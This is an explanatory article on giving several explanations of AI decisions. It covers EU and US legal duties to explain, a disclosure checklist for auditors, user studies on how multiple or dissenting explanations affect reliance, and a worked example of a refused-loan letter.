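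Even with full access, rerunning the code can confirm that the company's procedure produces the published explanation, but it cannot rule out that the company tried other procedures and discarded them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend constraints that apply before anyone sees the results, such as fixed seeds and common standards for each industry.

An auditor who can query the model can test more directly whether sex affects decisions, by changing the applicant's sex in every application and counting how many decisions change. The result doesn't depend on which explanations the company chose to show. The test would miss discrimination through other features correlated with sex, so it is only part of an audit.

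### What the law asks for

One of the EU AI Act's two relevant duties is to explain certain decisions. The European Commission's text of *Article 86*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The organisation that used the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not name a method, require the explanation to be stable, or mention alternatives. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

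The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare. Mahale relies on two of the listed items, "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Neither item mentions circuits, and a provider could describe a system's general logic without them. The 80% level is Mahale's proposal, so a provider can miss it without breaking the law.

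The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the wording of both provisions unchanged but lets smaller companies submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form. It also postpones the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) said would apply from 2 August 2026 in a consumer manual written before the amendment. However, it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

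In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary has long accepted more than one method of selecting them. A lender using a credit score may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed, which amounts to choosing the background data. In the earlier credit example, a similar change of comparison group made savings the top factor instead of income, so a lender could lawfully give different main reasons for the same refusal depending on the group it chose.

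Both legal systems treat a decision as having main elements or principal reasons that someone can list. Neither treats one method as the only way to find them, and neither generally requires the organisation to tell the person that another method would have given a different list. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the lender's true statement about income and years of work would be inadequate, because it leaves out the applicant's best ground for a challenge.

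### A disclosure checklist

Mahale's protocol and the recommendations of Hinns and colleagues overlap considerably. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that anyone who publishes an explanation as evidence should disclose the following:

1. **The claim and how it was derived.** Give the exact wording and the fixed rule that turns a result into that wording. Mahale advises against using a language model for this step, because it would add variation of its own.
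2. **The settings fixed by the question.** State the output, background data and type of ablation, with the reason for each.
3. **The settings left open.** List the options considered for each one, with a source or argument showing that a competent analyst could defend them.
4. **What was decided in advance.** Give the date of the plan, the seeds, and the rules for ranking explanations and breaking ties. Identify anything that changed after the results were known.
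5. **Restrictions on the search.** Name any features that the method could not change or mention. Give the computing budget as a number of model runs, because a time limit means different things on different machines.
6. **Every run, including failures.** Report how many specifications crashed or produced no explanation, broken down by setting.
7. **The spread of claims.** Report the modal share, the flip rate and the number of possible claims, and state the commonest claim that contradicts the published one.
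8. **Results at a fixed size.** If the specifications select explanations of very different sizes, report the flip rate within each size as well as overall.
9. **Direct tests.** For a sensitive feature such as sex, report how many decisions change when only that feature changes.
10. **The means to repeat the work.** Give auditors the code, the model version and enough access to run cases of their own choosing.

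## Presenting several explanations to people

A disclosure that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a rejected loan applicant. Only experiments can show whether a set of explanations helps the people who receive it, and the answer depends on what the researchers measure. Here, understanding means being able to predict what the model will do, and accuracy means making the right decision with its help. Trust is how much people say they believe in the model, reliance is how often they follow it, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong.

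People's trust in a model can change without changing how much they rely on it or how well they understand it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a research group's review of its own work, reports that simple heatmaps raised people's trust in an image classifier without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse. Asking people whether they like or trust a set of explanations therefore doesn't show whether they understand it.

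### Predicting what a classifier will do

The best evidence that several explanations can improve understanding comes from a study of attention graphs, which show several sufficient regions of a photograph and how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are removed from each one. Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 100 engineering students at their university. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one. In each question, the student saw a photograph and two copies with different parts hidden, and chose the copy that the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class.

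Of the 100 participants, 60 saw either an attention graph or one of two types of heatmap. Those with the graph answered an average of 8.6 of the ten questions correctly, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those with the heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. According to the group's review, people without any explanation averaged about 57%, so the heatmaps did not help. People with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while people with heatmaps were equally confident either way.

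The other 40 participants used reduced versions of the graph. One version lacked a feature that highlights the parts of the graph relevant to a chosen copy. The other kept the highlighting but only listed the sufficient regions as alternative explanations, without showing the effect of removing patches. Both groups scored significantly lower than those with the full graph, so to get the full benefit, people needed to see how the parts of each explanation worked together as well as the list of alternatives.

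Participants spent about 70% more time on the graphs than on heatmaps. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, an early version took 140% more time than having no explanation and did not improve people's answers, because they spent much of that time matching patches by eye. Adding the highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut response time by 30%, largely solving the overload without removing any explanations.

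The experiment suited the graphs in two ways. It used only photographs with several sufficient regions, although most photographs have only one by the same 90% standard. Its questions were also about hidden parts, which the graph displays and a heatmap does not. The result shows that people can use several explanations to answer a question those explanations address directly, but not that they would make better decisions or notice a biased classifier.

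### An argument for and an argument against

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, studied decisions instead. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a classifier that was wrong about eight of them. A second classifier disagreed with the first on all 20. There were four conditions:

- the first classifier's prediction alone
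- the prediction with highlighted words that supported it
- the same explanation, followed by the second classifier's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction with words for and against it, all from the first classifier

People who saw the second classifier's argument accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw both sides from one classifier, so the benefit came at least partly from showing that another model had reached a different conclusion, not just from giving people more to read.

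However, overall accuracy did not change significantly. If people rejected more of the wrong predictions but were right about as often, they must also have rejected more of the correct ones. For example, if agreement fell by 15 percentage points for the eight wrong predictions and by 10 points for the 12 correct ones, people would gain 1.2 correct answers and lose 1.2. If the classifier were wrong about only three of the 20 reviews, closer to its normal error rate of 13%, the same drops in agreement would add 0.45 correct answers and remove 1.7.

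Dissent is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong. One way to limit its drawbacks is to show it only where good models really disagree, which was 10% of the test reviews. Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to create dissent on demand. In one test, they trained a classifier on 320 reviews plus the review in question, labelled with the opposite answer. It gave the opposite prediction for that review 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate overall. If software can produce an opposing argument for almost any prediction, such an argument is weak evidence that the prediction is doubtful.

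Reported trust was also lowest among people who saw the dissenting argument. Lower trust may be appropriate for a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time, but an organisation might use it as a reason not to disclose disagreement. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 358 US adults, gives some reassurance. Participants rated the fairness of an AI system, were told that an equally good model would decide some cases differently, and rated it again. The overall rating did not change significantly, though participants became slightly more doubtful about the outcomes and slightly more positive about using the system at all.

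Participants did care how the disagreement was handled. When they chose between two ways of handling it, they picked a decision by a human expert 80% of the times it was offered, and a random choice only 28% of the times it was offered. They generally disliked ignoring the disagreement. The cases were hypothetical and involved conflicting predictions instead of conflicting explanations, but the results suggest that a notice of disagreement should come with a procedure for resolving it.

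### Counterfactuals as ranges

Instead of listing several counterfactuals, an explanation can give a range. A point counterfactual might be that the AI would predict a lower price for a house if its floor area were 95 m². An interval counterfactual would replace "95 m²" with "between 90 and 100 m²", covering many counterfactuals in one statement.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared these two forms with SHAP values and with no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices in three stages:

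1. **With the AI's prediction and an explanation.** People with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation. People with point counterfactuals or SHAP values did not.
2. **Without either.** Participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either task.
3. **Choosing who should estimate.** For each house, participants either let the AI estimate the price or did it themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the researchers hid three of the house's ten features, this difference disappeared, and every group chose the AI most of the time.

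The results support intervals over no explanation. They do not support the paper's conclusion that intervals are clearly superior, because the explanation types, including point counterfactuals, did not differ significantly from one another. The second stage, in which people had to predict the model's output, is the closest to the attention-graph test, and intervals did not help there.

The third stage also does not show that people relied on the AI at the right times. They generally made larger errors when they made their own estimates, so using the AI more was probably a good idea on average. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy to test whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones.

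Ranges also serve a different purpose from a list of distinct options. A range around "raise your income by 2" shows an applicant how much leeway they have, but not that higher savings would work too.

### When more explanations lead people astray

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of harm, from a loan-approval experiment with 306 people. Participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Most groups could also consult five types of explanation: SHAP values, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the general effect of one feature, a path through a decision tree, and a tool for trying out different applications.

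The groups differed in how they reached these explanations. The dashboard had a tab for each type. The guided conversation offered a menu of questions, and one version drew attention to the features the participant had called important. In the last group, people typed questions to a language model, which chose and described the explanations.

| What people had | Average time | Final accuracy | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's correct answer when they were wrong |
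|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prediction only | 22 min | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Guided conversation | 52 min | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Guided conversation about their own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| Language-model conversation | 62 min | 63% | 11% | 48% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but every group with explanations was significantly worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The effect was worst among users of the language model, who gave up their own correct answers in 89% of such cases. Their idea of which features mattered also matched the SHAP ranking less well than that of the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of understanding, and that fluent conversation strengthens it.

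The experiment had no group that saw only one explanation, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing several explanations from the effect of seeing any at all. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) comes closer to separating the two because it varied the amount of explanation people saw. When the medical model was wrong, people tended to be more confident in it the more explanation they saw.

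These results are consistent with the study of hotel reviews. Five explanations of one prediction can look like five reasons to believe it, while a dissenting explanation gives people a reason to believe the opposite prediction. An interface that presents several explanations should therefore make clear whether they are independent evidence that the prediction is correct. They usually aren't, because they only describe how one model reached the prediction.

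### All at once or one after another

Showing explanations one at a time gives people less to read at once, and the result of one test can determine which explanation is useful next. With the fire alarm, an engineer who reads the explanation "$x_1$ is 1" might switch off the first detector. If the alarm still sounds, the next useful explanation is one that does not use $x_1$. If the alarm stops, the second detector could not keep it on alone. But an engineer who never runs the test might never see the second explanation. Showing both at once avoids this risk.

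The loan experiment is the closest test of the two approaches. People either went through explanations step by step in a guided conversation or browsed them freely in a dashboard. The conversation took 18 minutes longer on average, with no significant difference in accuracy, trust or understanding. But the dashboard also displayed one explanation at a time, so nobody saw all five together. The conversation usually didn't base its next suggested explanation on a test result, so the experiment did not test the kind of sequence in the alarm example either.

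For now, whether to show explanations together or in sequence has to depend on the task. Someone choosing between a higher income and higher savings needs to see both options side by side. A sequence can work for finding a fault, as long as each step includes a test and the software lists the explanations not yet examined.

### Keeping a theory that can change

A sequence of tests is more useful if the next person can build on the results. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a permanent record for each model. The record contains the model's observed inputs and predictions, readable rules that reproduce all those predictions, a procedure for revising the rules, and documentation. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, the view in philosophy of science that a theory must fit everything observed but need not be true of what nobody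 can observe.

Suppose a bank's model adds 2 × income to savings and approves scores of 15 or more, and the record for the model begins with the rule "refuse if income is below 5". The model then approves someone with income 4 and savings 8, who scores 16, so the rule becomes "refuse if income is below 5 and savings are below 8". The new rule fits everyone so far, but it is wrong about a person with income 4 and savings 7, who would score 15. Nobody will notice the error until such a person applies.

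Müller and colleagues built a record like this for a neural network that predicts the age group of abalone, a type of shellfish. Their software also runs LIME on each case to choose up to three important features. It revises the rules if LIME picks a new combination of features, if a case falls outside all the existing rules for its combination, or if a rule gives the wrong class. Of 4,177 cases, 187 (4.5%) led to a revision, and the final record had 20 rules. One user can use the record to see why the model made a prediction, another to see what would change it, and a developer to see which features matter for which cases.

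A shared record should make answers to different people more consistent, although the researchers have not tested it on users. The record keeps only one set of rules, when many others could fit the same cases. Adding LIME's results narrows the choice, but LIME samples at random, so some revisions may reflect variation between runs. An analyst who wants to preserve several explanations should also store the competing rule sets and the case that eliminated each one.

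### Browsing sets of models

When the alternatives are whole models, there may be thousands of them, and developers need tools to explore them. *VAR* draws each model as a dot on a chart. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as accuracy on the training data, accuracy on new data, and the number of leaves in a decision tree. One view fills the space between the dots with colour. This makes trends easier to see, but the colour between dots is interpolated and does not describe any model. TimberTrek, an older tool, arranges decision trees in rings according to their decision rules.

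*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) lets experts look through many good additive models and edit the curves that show each feature's effect. A doctor could, for example, look for an equally accurate model in which risk never falls with age. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard for software that trains many models automatically. The dashboard lists the models in the Rashomon set and shows which features are most often among the top three. It also shows the range of predictions for each case, which helps users find people whose outcome depends on the choice of model.

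There is little evidence that these tools lead to better choices. Five experts tried VAR and praised it but complained about overlapping dots, and the study did not measure whether they chose better models. The paper on additive models does not resolve how a person could make sense of so many combinations of features. A sensible starting view would show a few models that differ in ways that matter for the decision, with the full set available for checking.

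### A layout for a refused loan

Suppose the bank does not publish its formula, and it refuses an applicant with income 3 and savings 5, who scores 11. Approved applicants have an average income of 6 and average savings of 6. Those who only just passed have averages of 3.5 and 8. Compared with all approved applicants, income lowers this person's score by 6 points and savings by 1. Compared with those who only just passed, income lowers it by 1 and savings by 3. Some equally accurate models would have approved the application. The bank could present this as follows:

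| Part of the letter | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Decision | Your application scored 11. It needed 15. |
| What you can do | Any one of these would have been enough: 2 more in income; 4 more in savings; or 1 more in income and 2 more in savings. |
| What all our explanations agree on | Your income and your savings both lowered your score. |
| Where they differ, and why | Income mattered more when we compared you with everyone we approved. Savings mattered more when we compared you with people who only just passed. |
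| Review | Other models that are just as accurate would have approved you. You can ask a loan officer to look at your application again. |

The applicant can act on the options, so they come before the reasons. The disagreement about the main reason takes only two sentences because it does not change what would have been enough for approval. The bank should remove any option that the applicant could not carry out. The offer of a review is separate from the reasons because the bank did not use the other models to make this decision.

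Before using the letter, the bank could test it the way the attention graphs were tested, by asking readers to predict a new case. For example, it could ask whether the applicant would have succeeded with 1 more in income and 1 more in savings. The correct answer is no, because the score would be 14.

A developer needs the same information organised around causes and tests. The page should show separately the differences caused by random sampling, the comparison group and the trained model. Suppose one of the equally accurate models calculates income + 2 × savings and approves scores of 13 or more, so it would approve this applicant. To find out which model is better for such cases, the developer needs repayment records for people on whom the two models disagree. The bank has no such records for people it refused, but it does have them for people with high incomes and low savings. For example,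 the current model approves someone with income 7 and savings 1, with a score of 15, while the other model would refuse them, with a score of 9. The page should link the disagreement to those records.

An auditor needs to know how the bank chose what the applicant saw, so the auditor's version should include the items on the disclosure checklist. It should also give the share of all applicants for whom equally accurate models disagree, which Meyer and colleagues recommend including in model documentation. A dated history should show which cases led the bank to revise its explanations. The auditor should also be able to enter new applications and compare the model's decisions with what the letter would lead a reader to expect.
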